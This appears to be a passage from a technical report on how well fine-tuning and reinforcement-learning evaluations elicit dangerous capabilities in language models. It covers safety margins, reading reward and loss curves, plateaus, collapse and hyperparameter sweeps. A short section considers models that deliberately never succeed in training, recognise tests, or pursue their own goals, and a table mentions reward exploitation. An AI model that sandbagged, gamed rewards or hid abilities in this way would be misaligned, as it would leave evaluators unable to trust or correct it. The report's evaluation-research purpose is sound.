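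In the last row, OpenAI revised its result within three months. It attributed the change to "updated evaluation methodology" without giving details, so some of the difference may come from changes to the tasks or the grading.

These cases show that tests can greatly underestimate a model, but not how often this happens, because a team that tries to beat a score and fails has less reason to publish. METR did publish one such result, finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds. Several of the early scores also came from tests with very little elicitation, which would have failed even METR's minimum requirements, so these cases are much stronger evidence against quick tests than against careful ones. Underestimates still occur, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside teams have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater hacking ability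 in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

### Would a safety margin cover the difference?

A developer can allow for under-elicitation by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If a score of 50% would be dangerous, for example, it could add safeguards at 20%. This 30-point margin would have covered the 25-point rise in o1-preview's score, but not GPT-4o's 42-point rise on InterCode-CTF or the gain of almost 35 points that Qwen3-8B made when SFT came before RL.

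A margin can account for the gains that usually remain after careful work, if somebody has measured those gains on similar models. It can't make up for using the wrong method, because a margin wide enough for that would lead evaluators to class almost every model as dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart criticise a related kind of margin, in which developers watch for easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The easier and dangerous skills might appear together, and a better elicitation method could improve both at once.

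Some evaluators think benchmarks already overstate real-world capability, which gives their estimates a safety margin. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, because agents rarely do as well in real situations as on benchmarks and tend to improve fairly smoothly. That is a reasonable guide to what current agents will do in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who fine-tunes a model for one real-world task.

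### Limiting the claim to a method and a budget

An evaluator can avoid the logical objection by claiming less. It can replace "this model cannot break into the network" with "this model stayed below 20% after SFT on 10,000 transcripts and $50,000 of RL, with this scaffold". A later success with another method wouldn't contradict the narrower claim.

The narrower claim is useful if it covers everything the relevant attackers could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, but they doubt that current evaluations are good enough and think evaluators need some advantage over attackers, such as fine-tuning access. Evaluators lose that advantage if the weights are published or leak.

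Readers also need to see the qualifications. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how academic papers describe their tests of language models. They searched 112,303 records dated from 2022 to April 2026 and used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The AI model then extracted the claims in each abstract and, for the 4,766 papers with readable full text, the settings the researchers had reported. Two people coded a sample to check the AI model's work.

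Only 21.2% of full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of the test. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, although the papers had tested particular models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind on an index of general capability, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may also be more careful in other ways, so the true gap for the rest is hard to guess.

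The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests. They expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further from the frontier, but the data did not confirm this. Few of the papers describe tests that resemble a fine-tuning run for dangerous capabilities. The audit does suggest that policymakers will often hear a carefully qualified result without its qualifications, and a report on a fine-tuning run can omit many more settings than a report on a chatbot test.

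### Testing again, and letting someone else try

Evaluators who repeat an evaluation as methods improve can report that a model could not do a task as of a given month, rather than that it cannot do it. OpenAI's second look at o1-preview shows how quickly such a result can change. Retesting addresses most worries about misuse as long as the developer keeps control of the weights, though users may still have a better method before the developer learns of it and retests.

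A second team that tries to beat the score is more likely than the original team to catch a mistake, especially if it chooses its own data and training code. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, propose paying bounties for this kind of work. They opened two hacking competitions to teams running AI agents, one with about 400 teams and the other with about 8,000. The AI teams placed in the top 5% and the top 10%, for total prizes of $7,500. The results show that outsiders will do good elicitation work for little money, although nobody in these competitions was trying to overturn a particular negative result.

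This reply best addresses the sceptics' main complaint, because it produces data on how often verdicts are wrong. Suppose second teams re-examined 20 randomly chosen cleared models and raised none above the threshold. At 95% confidence, such teams could overturn at most about 14% of similar verdicts. The true error rate could be higher, because both teams might miss the same ability. Bounties also suit some subjects better than others, since a developer can invite strangers to solve hacking puzzles but can't sensibly invite them to train a model to make biological weapons.

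### When the model does the eliciting

These replies all work better for misuse by people than for a model that pursues its own goals. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator had found. Matching the effort of human attackers would then be the wrong standard, because the model might be better than they are at drawing out its own abilities.

They also doubt that fine-tuning could reveal abilities beyond human level, since people have no examples to train the model on. This is a good objection to SFT but a weaker one to RL, which only needs a grader that can recognise success. A program can check that an attack worked even if no human would have thought of that attack. However, RL would have nothing to reinforce if the model deliberately never succeeded.

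Outside evaluators may find this harder to rule out as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, and may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control without it.

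## Does the reward curve show that training had finished?

An evaluator who limits a verdict to one method and one budget must still show that training had finished. The training curves are the main evidence of this, but curves of the same shape can have very different causes.

### What the curves measure

The reward curve rises when the model gets better at earning reward on its training tasks, which isn't always the same as completing them. The validation curve is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, because it shows success on tasks kept out of training. But it is often noisy, because running an agent takes a lot of compute and so the curve is usually measured on few tasks.

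SFT has a loss curve instead of a reward curve. The loss is the average of −log π over the text the model is learning to imitate, so it falls as the model gives that text a higher probability. *SignalReasoner* (2026) describes training a small model on maths problems about wireless signals. The training loss fell from about 0.75 to 0.36, which, in natural logarithms, means the typical probability of the next token rose from 47% to 70%.

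Loss and task success can diverge because the loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose a transcript has 5,000 tokens and success depends on ten of them, such as the choice of a command. If training raises the model's chance of getting each of the ten right from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%, while the average loss falls by only about 0.001. The loss can also fall steadily because the model is learning the layout and tone of the transcripts, while its choice of commands stays the same. And the loss only measures how well the model predicts transcripts that someone else produced. In the test, the agent has to carry on from its own mistakes, which may not appear in the training data.

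The loss on held-out transcripts is no easier to interpret. In the *SignalReasoner* run it fell from 1.01 to 0.684, then rose slowly to about 0.71. Starting RL from the final checkpoint gave noticeably worse results than starting from an earlier one, which fits the usual advice to stop when this loss starts to rise. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that an eventual rise in held-out loss went with better results after RL. Overfitting may do harm only past a certain point. An evaluator who plans to follow SFT with RL can choose a checkpoint by comparing short RL runs started from two or three of them, instead of relying on the loss.

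### A curve that is still rising

The easiest case to recognise is a run that stopped too early. The hard part is estimating how much further the model would have gone. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with maths problems. They found that success on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

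R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises.

For example, in a run with R₀ = 0.10, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, the model's success rate is 27% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 43% after 4,000 and 54% after 16,000. If a 50% success rate would be dangerous, an evaluator who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would conclude that the model was safely below that threshold, although doubling the compute would have raised its success rate to 50%.

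The same example shows why compute should be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours adds about eight points, while going from 15,000 to 16,000 adds only 0.3. On a linear axis the second stretch looks flat, but the model is still almost six points below its ceiling.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast. They suggest an error margin of ±0.02 for A, based on how much it varied across three repeats of a smaller run.

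### How uncertain the ceiling is

Few safety evaluators could afford a run like that, and an early fit says much less about A. The second row below comes from the same formula with A = 0.80, B = 0.87 and C_mid = 3,900:

| GPU-hours | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Second run | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

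The two runs stay less than half a point apart for the first 2,000 hours. An evaluator who makes one attempt at each of 200 validation tasks would get scores with a standard error of about three points, so they couldn't tell the runs apart. But if 65% were the dangerous level, the first model would never reach it, while the second would reach it after about 17,400 hours. At the hourly price Wei and colleagues paid for an H100, that much training would cost less than $80,000, well within the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

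The estimated ceiling also depends on which formula is fitted. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to hours 1,500 to 50,000 of their longest run, they got a ceiling of 100%, but starting the fit at 5,000 hours gave 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%. They left out about the first 1,500 hours of most runs because early training often departs from the curve. An evaluator whose whole run lasts 1,500 hours may therefore have no suitable data to fit.

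Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts on two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base. They fitted a sigmoid and a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 training steps. Both curves usually matched those steps almost perfectly. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The results of the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while those of the model trained on maths and code levelled off. The forecasts worked well for maths but were less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to what an agent does.

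There is little evidence yet that agentic training follows a sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn and agentic RL to future work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments, and that any fitted law needs testing with more compute than was used to fit it. So if the curve is still rising, the best next test is to write down a forecast and keep training. If the money has run out, the evaluator can report the range of ceilings that fit the data about equally well. In the example above, that range would include both 60% and 80%.

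Even a well-measured A is only the ceiling for one training recipe, and the same model may have a higher ceiling under another. Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.61 to about 0.645 by letting the model write longer answers. The longer setting needed more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint of its gain, so an evaluator comparing the two settings after a short run would probably have chosen the one with the lower ceiling.

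### A curve that is flat from the start

A reward curve that never leaves zero is often weak evidence that the model can't do the task, because the model may have had nothing to learn from.

The reason lies in the formula that Orchard used to compare rollouts of the same task, a method known as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each rollout's weight Aᵢ is its reward rᵢ minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation plus a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (This Aᵢ has nothing to do with the ceiling A.) With G rollouts in the group, each update moves the model's weights in the direction

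Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(rollout i),

where ∇log π is the change that would make that rollout more likely. If every rollout fails, every rᵢ is 0 and so is the mean. Every Aᵢ is then 0 and the sum vanishes, whatever the rollouts contained. A rollout that came within one command of success counts the same as one that did nothing. The sum also vanishes when every rollout succeeds.

If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of at least one success is therefore

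1 − (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.001 and G = 16, that is 1.6%. Khatri and colleagues used 48 groups of 16 in each training step. At this success rate, about 46% of such steps would contain no success anywhere. The chance that a group contains at least one success rises quickly with p and G:

| Success rate per attempt | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
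| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

As tasks get longer, p falls very fast. An agent that must get 30 steps right and succeeds at each one 80% of the time will finish about once in 800 attempts. Its reward curve can stay flat even though it is fairly good at every step.

Even on easy training sets, many groups give no signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of groups, each with four rollouts, gave no signal during one stretch of training on school maths. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a checkpoint's performance and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. Some of that correlation is inevitable, since a better model fails fewer problems, but the share is easy to log, and an evaluator can use it to judge whether a flat curve means anything.

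An evaluator can't use movement in the weights as a substitute. Many training setups add a penalty for straying from the original model or a bonus for varied output. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that these terms kept changing the model at full strength even when the rewards in a group barely differed. The logs of such a run show the weights moving although the model is learning almost nothing about the task.

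### Getting a flat run moving

The usual remedies all raise the chance that a group contains both successes and failures.

**Easier tasks.** The evaluator can begin with tasks the model sometimes solves and work up to harder ones. Peng and colleagues kept only tasks their model had solved at least once, but that filter would leave nothing to train on if the model had never solved any. The kind of easier task also matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried two intermediate stages of similar difficulty before a hard family of programming puzzles. Training on pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the hard family, which also involves finding patterns, while training on puzzles that treat colours as binary digits led to no progress on it.

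An SFT warm start on a few good transcripts can raise p from almost nothing to a few per cent, as Raoof and colleagues' result with Qwen3-8B suggests. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports that RL failed without SFT, but also that RL couldn't restore performance on unfamiliar tasks after too much SFT had caused extreme overfitting.

Partial credit, a reward for each completed step, gives rollouts different scores even when none succeeds. But the model may learn to collect this credit without finishing the task.

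If each rollout has a 0.001 probability of success, increasing the group from 16 rollouts to 512 raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 40%, but uses 32 times as much compute for sampling.

If a task has a known solution, an evaluator can also start the model partway through it and let the model finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the solution to supply so that the model succeeds at a useful rate. Other methods, including DAPO according to *EP-GRPO* (2026), discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. Resampling saves compute when some tasks give mixed results, but it doesn't help on tasks the model never solves.

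### Learning that arrives late

A remedy may take a long time to show any effect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs for a puzzle game, using a language they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen it before. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

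They next gave partial credit for each test passed. The reward rose and levelled off after about 100 steps, with fully correct programs still below 0.01%. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model's success rate stayed under 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved nearly all the puzzles.

Stopping this experiment would have looked sensible after plain GRPO, after the partial credit levelled off, or 400 steps into the final stage, but an evaluator who stopped at any of these points would have recorded a failure. The GRPO formula helps to explain the jump. A single success in a group of 16 gets a weight of about +3.9, so each rare success has a large effect on the model's update. That makes the next success more likely, and more groups begin to contribute to training.

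Reusing earlier successes in later groups made the jump come sooner, but the model then took longer to converge. On another family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a full solution. This is better evidence of a limit than the failure of plain GRPO, because partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but it comes from one remedy and one small model.

There is no formula for how long to wait. In another experiment by the same team, on simulating bouncing balls, the jump came at around step 200. An evaluator with a flat curve should first measure p with many attempts per task, then apply at least one remedy and watch for rare successes as well as the average. A rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.5% makes successes fifty times as common but is invisible on an ordinary plot.

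### A rise that levels off

A reward curve that rises and then levels off is better evidence of a limit than one that never rises, because the rise shows that the training can teach the model something. Whether anything would have raised the reward further depends on why it leveled off.

One candidate is a loss of entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −average of log π(next token),

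taken over text the model writes itself. RL usually lowers entropy as the model settles on what works. If it settles too early, its 16 attempts at a task become near-copies that all succeed or all fail, and the zero-gradient problem returns.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) gives an empirical formula from earlier work, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is the model's entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, performance is 0.37 when H is 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.50 when H is zero. If the formula holds, performance improves only as entropy falls, and training is over when entropy reaches zero.

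The experiments support that picture only in part. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy ran out after about 175 steps of ordinary GRPO, and the test score levelled off at about the same time. A version that held entropy stable kept improving. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source RL library verl, reports that one method of preserving entropy raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 45.8 to 52.2. An evaluator who treated the GRPO plateau as that model's limit would have underestimated its score by at least six points.

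But Khatri and colleagues compared two runs whose entropy fell almost identically, and the one with larger batches did much better. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found entropy an unreliable guide to performance on most benchmarks. Too much entropy causes trouble as well. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a standard fix that prevents the early loss of entropy but not a later stall. Low entropy at a plateau is a good reason to try a run that preserves entropy, but it doesn't prove that low entropy caused the plateau. Even if entropy was healthy, the model may have stalled below its limit.

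Experiments with very long runs suggest how much a model can still improve after its scores level off. *BroRL* (2025) starts from a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 RL steps. With 16 rollouts per prompt, further training soon stalled. Between 225 and 535 extra steps, the model's maths score stayed at about 62, and its score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell from 62.10 to 61.45. With 512 rollouts per prompt, the same starting model reached 63.0 on maths and also improved on code and puzzles. So the model could still improve, but a large change in method gained only one or two points over the stalled run. A gain that small would change a verdict only if the model was already close to the threshold.

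The run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) penalised the model for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of itself. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced that copy with the current model and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, which allowed training to continue.

The reward may also be too coarse to teach the model anything more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching and rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its score rose smoothly and levelled off at around step 2,000, below the published score of a smaller agent. The reward gave no information about when to search again or how to improve a weak query. Without the smaller agent's score, the curve would have suggested that training had finished.

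The next test for a plateau is therefore to change one likely cause and continue from the same checkpoint, whether by adding rollouts, doing a reset, preserving entropy, or using a more detailed reward. If several such changes each add only a point or two, the evaluator has a much better case that training had finished. A faulty grader or a poorly chosen learning rate could also explain a plateau, and the evaluator can't tell which by training for longer.

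### A rise that ends in collapse

Some runs improve and then become unstable. The final checkpoint may score below the original model, as Qwen3-8B's did after RL alone. An evaluator can avoid that drop by using the best checkpoint, as METR's rule requires, but that checkpoint still lacks whatever the model would have learned if training had stayed stable.

Agents seem especially prone to this. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on simple multi-turn games and found that many began with varied reasoning and ended up repeating fixed phrases. Entropy and the spread of rewards within a group often became erratic before the average reward fell, so they can serve as early warnings. By the time the gradient norm (the size of the update) spiked, the collapse was usually irreversible.

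In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues found a form of collapse that entropy doesn't reveal, which they call template collapse. The agent's reasoning on each task is varied but has little to do with the task. To detect this, they take the reasoning from a batch of, say, 64 tasks and calculate which task makes each piece of reasoning most probable. The calculation usually picks the right task if the agent is responding to its tasks, but is right only about one time in 64 if the reasoning has become a template.

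This kind of measure had a correlation of up to 0.39 with final performance, while entropy had a slightly negative one. That is too weak to judge a single run by, but much better than entropy. Wang and colleagues blame tasks on which all rollouts earn similar rewards, because the penalty terms then dominate the update. Training only on the tasks with the widest spread of rewards improved results in planning, maths, web navigation and coding.

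Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, give the clearest case of a collapse that looks like inability. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on multi-turn tasks in which it had to call software tools. Its score fell to zero. The model had started to produce the special tokens that open a tool call and end a turn in the wrong places, until it wrote little else. They then tested it on a second benchmark, in two formats:

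| Test | Before training | After RL alone |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark used in training | 3.5% | 0% |
| New tools, same format as in training | 31.6% | 0% |
| New tools, different format | 26.0% | 24.8% |

With a different format, the model kept nearly all of its original ability. An evaluator who saw only the first two rows could easily have concluded that it couldn't use tools. But the points it kept came from the simpler tests, and in the different format it scored zero on multi-turn tasks both before and after training.

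With SFT before RL, the same model reached 17.3% on the training benchmark. For a slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, SFT only delayed the collapse. Alternating RL with SFT on the tasks where every rollout had failed did work, raising the larger model's score from 12.5% to 23.3%.

Researchers don't agree on a general cause of collapse. For search agents alone, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists several explanations, including template collapse, an imbalance between positive and negative weights, and successful and failed attempts that share so many actions that punishing the failures also suppresses the successes. Khatri and colleagues found a simpler warning sign in their maths runs, where training usually became unstable once the model was running out of space on 10–15% of its answers. Agents with long transcripts can easily reach that level.

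After a collapse, the evaluator should score the last checkpoint before reward dropped, read some transcripts from before and after the drop, and try the collapsed model in another format. If the transcripts are full of broken tool calls, the evaluator has to fix the problem and repeat the run before counting the original failure against the model.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

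A less visible cause of both plateaus and collapses is the software. Most RL systems use one program, the inference engine, to produce rollouts quickly, and another, the training engine, to calculate the updates. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their sums differently. They therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities:

π_train(token) ≠ π_infer(token).

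The update formula assumes that the rollouts come from the model being trained. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, because of the mismatch between training and inference, they come from a slightly different model.

Small differences between the two engines compound over a long attempt. If their probabilities differ by about 1% on each token, in random directions, their probabilities for a whole 10,000-token attempt will typically differ by a factor of two or three. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) distinguishes two resulting problems. The updates are biased, and the finished model suits the training engine rather than the engine that will run it in the test. Reweighting the rollouts can correct the first problem but not the second.

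A mismatch between the two engines can greatly affect a verdict. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer at higher precision in both engines, the ceiling A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that making the two engines agree exactly raised success on school maths from 0.60 to 0.73. In both cases the worse run still learned, so its reward curve may have looked normal.

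The size of the effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices, removing the higher precision made little difference to their 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt a larger one. An evaluator can check for a mismatch by giving the same rollouts to both engines and comparing the probabilities. If these differ substantially, the evaluator can then do a short rerun with matching engines. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly, with some loss of speed.

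### Training reward up, validation flat

In the last pattern, training reward keeps rising but the model does no better on the validation tasks. The model may have memorised its training tasks (overfitting), found a way to earn the reward without doing them (reward exploitation), or learned a real skill that doesn't carry over because the validation tasks are too different.

Three measurements on the same checkpoint can separate these. In the table, "low" means no better than before training:

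| Likely cause | Training tasks, regraded by a person or a stricter grader | New tasks from the same source | Validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation | Low | Low | Low |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Low |
| Tasks too different | High | High | Low |

Partial credit can produce the pattern in the first row even when the model isn't cheating. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the reward for passing individual tests rose while almost no program passed all of them. This is a good reason to plot full success separately from reward.

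Overfitting is a particular risk when the evaluator has few tasks, as OpenAI did with 264 hacking challenges. The evaluator can fix it by adding tasks, or by using an earlier checkpoint if the validation score rose before it stalled.

The third row is probably common in safety evaluations, because evaluators often train on tasks that are easier or less dangerous than the ones they care about. Khatri and colleagues saw a mild version when they used small batches. Success on held-out problems from the training source kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks stalled. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other kinds of task one got better and the other got worse. A validation set drawn from the training source would have shown improvement in all of these runs. An evaluator therefore needs two validation sets, one that resembles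 the training tasks and one that resembles the final test.

### What an evaluator should publish

Readers need more than the final score to judge whether training had finished. OpenAI published none of the following curves for the cybersecurity run on gpt-oss. Apart from the validation attempts and the extra training, they require only data that a training run already produces or can easily log.

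| What to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Success on both validation sets at every checkpoint, plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, with the number of tasks and attempts | Whether the model was still improving, and whether the measurements could have shown it |
| Training reward and full task success as separate curves | Whether the model was only collecting partial credit |
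| The share of groups in which every rollout failed, and in which every rollout succeeded | Whether the model had anything to learn from |
| Entropy, gradient norm and the share of attempts cut off for length | Whether the run was becoming unstable |
| The gap between the two engines' probabilities | Whether the software was holding the model back |
| A forecast made partway through, with the later scores beside it | Whether the fitted ceiling deserves any trust |
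| Every restart, reset and change of reward, with its effect | Which explanations for a plateau the evaluator has tested |

The evaluator should also state the stopping rule and when they chose it. For a rising curve, a reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the compute adds less than three points, measured with enough attempts to detect a change that small. In the first worked example, training would continue to 32,000 GPU-hours, where the model scores 57% against a ceiling of 60%. An evaluator who can't afford that can still report the last doubling of compute and how many points it added.

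This rule fails for a flat curve, because doubling the compute adds nothing until the model starts to learn. Sun and colleagues' model would have met the rule at step 400 of its final stage. For a flat run, the evaluator should instead list the remedies they tried, how long they gave each one, and how often a group contained a success afterwards. If groups still almost never contained a success, the run tested the training signal rather than the model.

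## Could other training settings have given a different result?

The training curves can show that a run had finished, but only under the settings the evaluator chose. These settings, or hyperparameters, include the size of each update, the length of each attempt and the mix of training tasks. In a hyperparameter sweep, the evaluator repeats training with different settings to find those that work. A failed sweep is better evidence of a limit in the model than a single failed run, but how much better depends on how many settings the evaluator tried and whether any of them could have worked.

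### The learning rate and the share of the model to train

In its simplest form, a training step moves the model's weights θ to

θ − η·g,

where g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the learning rate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company that sells fine-tuning as a service, describes this as usually the most important setting.

The best learning rate depends on how much of the model the evaluator trains. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds a small correction:

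W′ = W + (α/r)·BA.

Training changes only the thin matrices B and A. The rank r sets the correction's capacity, and α is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which saves a lot of memory.

In learning-rate sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found a similar ratio on Qwen3-4B. An evaluator who switches to LoRA but keeps a learning rate meant for full fine-tuning is therefore training at roughly a tenth of the best rate. However, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes a common set-up in which the two best rates are the same. The findings probably differ because the set-ups initialise and scale LoRA's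 A and B matrices differently.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL on maths problems, even at rank 1, when the learning rate was good. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information RL provides. Each attempt produces one reward, which carries about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. The argument should also hold for agents that receive one reward per attempt, but the experiments covered only maths.

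SFT can supply far more information, up to about one bit per token, so 10,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each contain up to 50 million bits. The rank-1 correction can store about 6 million. The model needs less than the full 50 million because it doesn't have to memorise every transcript, but a low rank could still limit a large SFT stage. The choice of layers matters too. Many recipes apply LoRA only to the attention layers, which did clearly worse than applying it to the larger feed-forward layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

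### The length of an attempt and the size of a group

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to repair software, with three different limits on each attempt:

| Limit per attempt | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tool calls, 3,000 tokens | 3% | 3% |
| 25 tool calls, 4,000 tokens | 4% | 18% |
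| 40 tool calls, 6,000 tokens | 4% | 22% |

An evaluator who had picked the first limit would have seen no learning. Trying all three limits on the untrained model wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its score hardly changed between them. The exact scores are uncertain because the experiment used only 90 training tasks and 25 test tasks. Either the extra calls or the extra tokens could have caused the difference in results.

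Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a text adventure that takes four steps to solve. The model reached 55% with a limit of six steps, 73% with eight and 88% with 16. They call the gains beyond eight steps marginal, but a 15-point difference could easily change a safety verdict.

There is no simple rule for choosing the batch size, the amount of data used for each update. Khatri and colleagues got better results from RL with larger batches, while Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning during SFT.

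Published agentic recipes often use small GRPO groups. *T$^2$PO* (2026) uses groups of five or eight, and *Dr. MAS* (2026) uses groups of five for its search task. Groups that small may almost never contain a success on the hard tasks in a safety evaluation, which leaves the reward curve flat.

### A penalty that can create a ceiling

Many RL recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original's. It helps keep training stable, but it can also limit the final score.

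Take the simplest version, in which success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the penalty applies to the whole attempt. If the original model succeeds with probability p, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that succeeds with probability

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

With p = 1%, the ceiling is about 7% when β is 0.5, 36% when β is 0.25, and over 99% when β is 0.1. At β = 0.5, training could work perfectly and still level off at 7%. Recipes scale the penalty in different ways, so their values of β aren't directly comparable. The practical way to test whether the penalty caused a plateau is to continue training from that point with the penalty removed or greatly reduced.

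### The training tasks and the random seed

The mix of training tasks can matter as much as any hyperparameter. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained the same small model on different versions of their text adventure, with the same amount of RL data each time. They tested it on a version with four times as many rooms and four times as many objects, where the untrained model scored 3%. Training with extra rooms raised the score to 51%, as high as training on the test version itself, while training with extra objects raised it to only 27%. Extra objects made the game harder than extra rooms did, so an evaluator could reasonably have chosen to train with extra objects and got the lower score. The gap between the best and worst data sources was even larger in Raoof and colleagues' comparison.

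Results also vary by chance, as Niyigaba and colleagues' repeated runs showed, but a large spread between seeds may be a sign of poor settings. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) chose settings of varying quality for an image classifier and retrained it 128 times with each. The worst settings gave widely scattered results, while the better ones all had about the same small spread. If agentic training behaves similarly, an evaluator whose results vary widely between seeds should look for better settings before blaming the model.

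### How much a failed sweep rules out

Suppose a share q of the settings in the search range would work. The chance that n random trials include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Share of settings that work | 5 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials | 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | nearly 100% |

If 5% of training settings work, an evaluator who tries ten has a 60% chance of finding none that work. If every trial fails, the share of working settings could still be as high as 26% after ten trials, 7% after 40 or 5% after 60, at 95% confidence.

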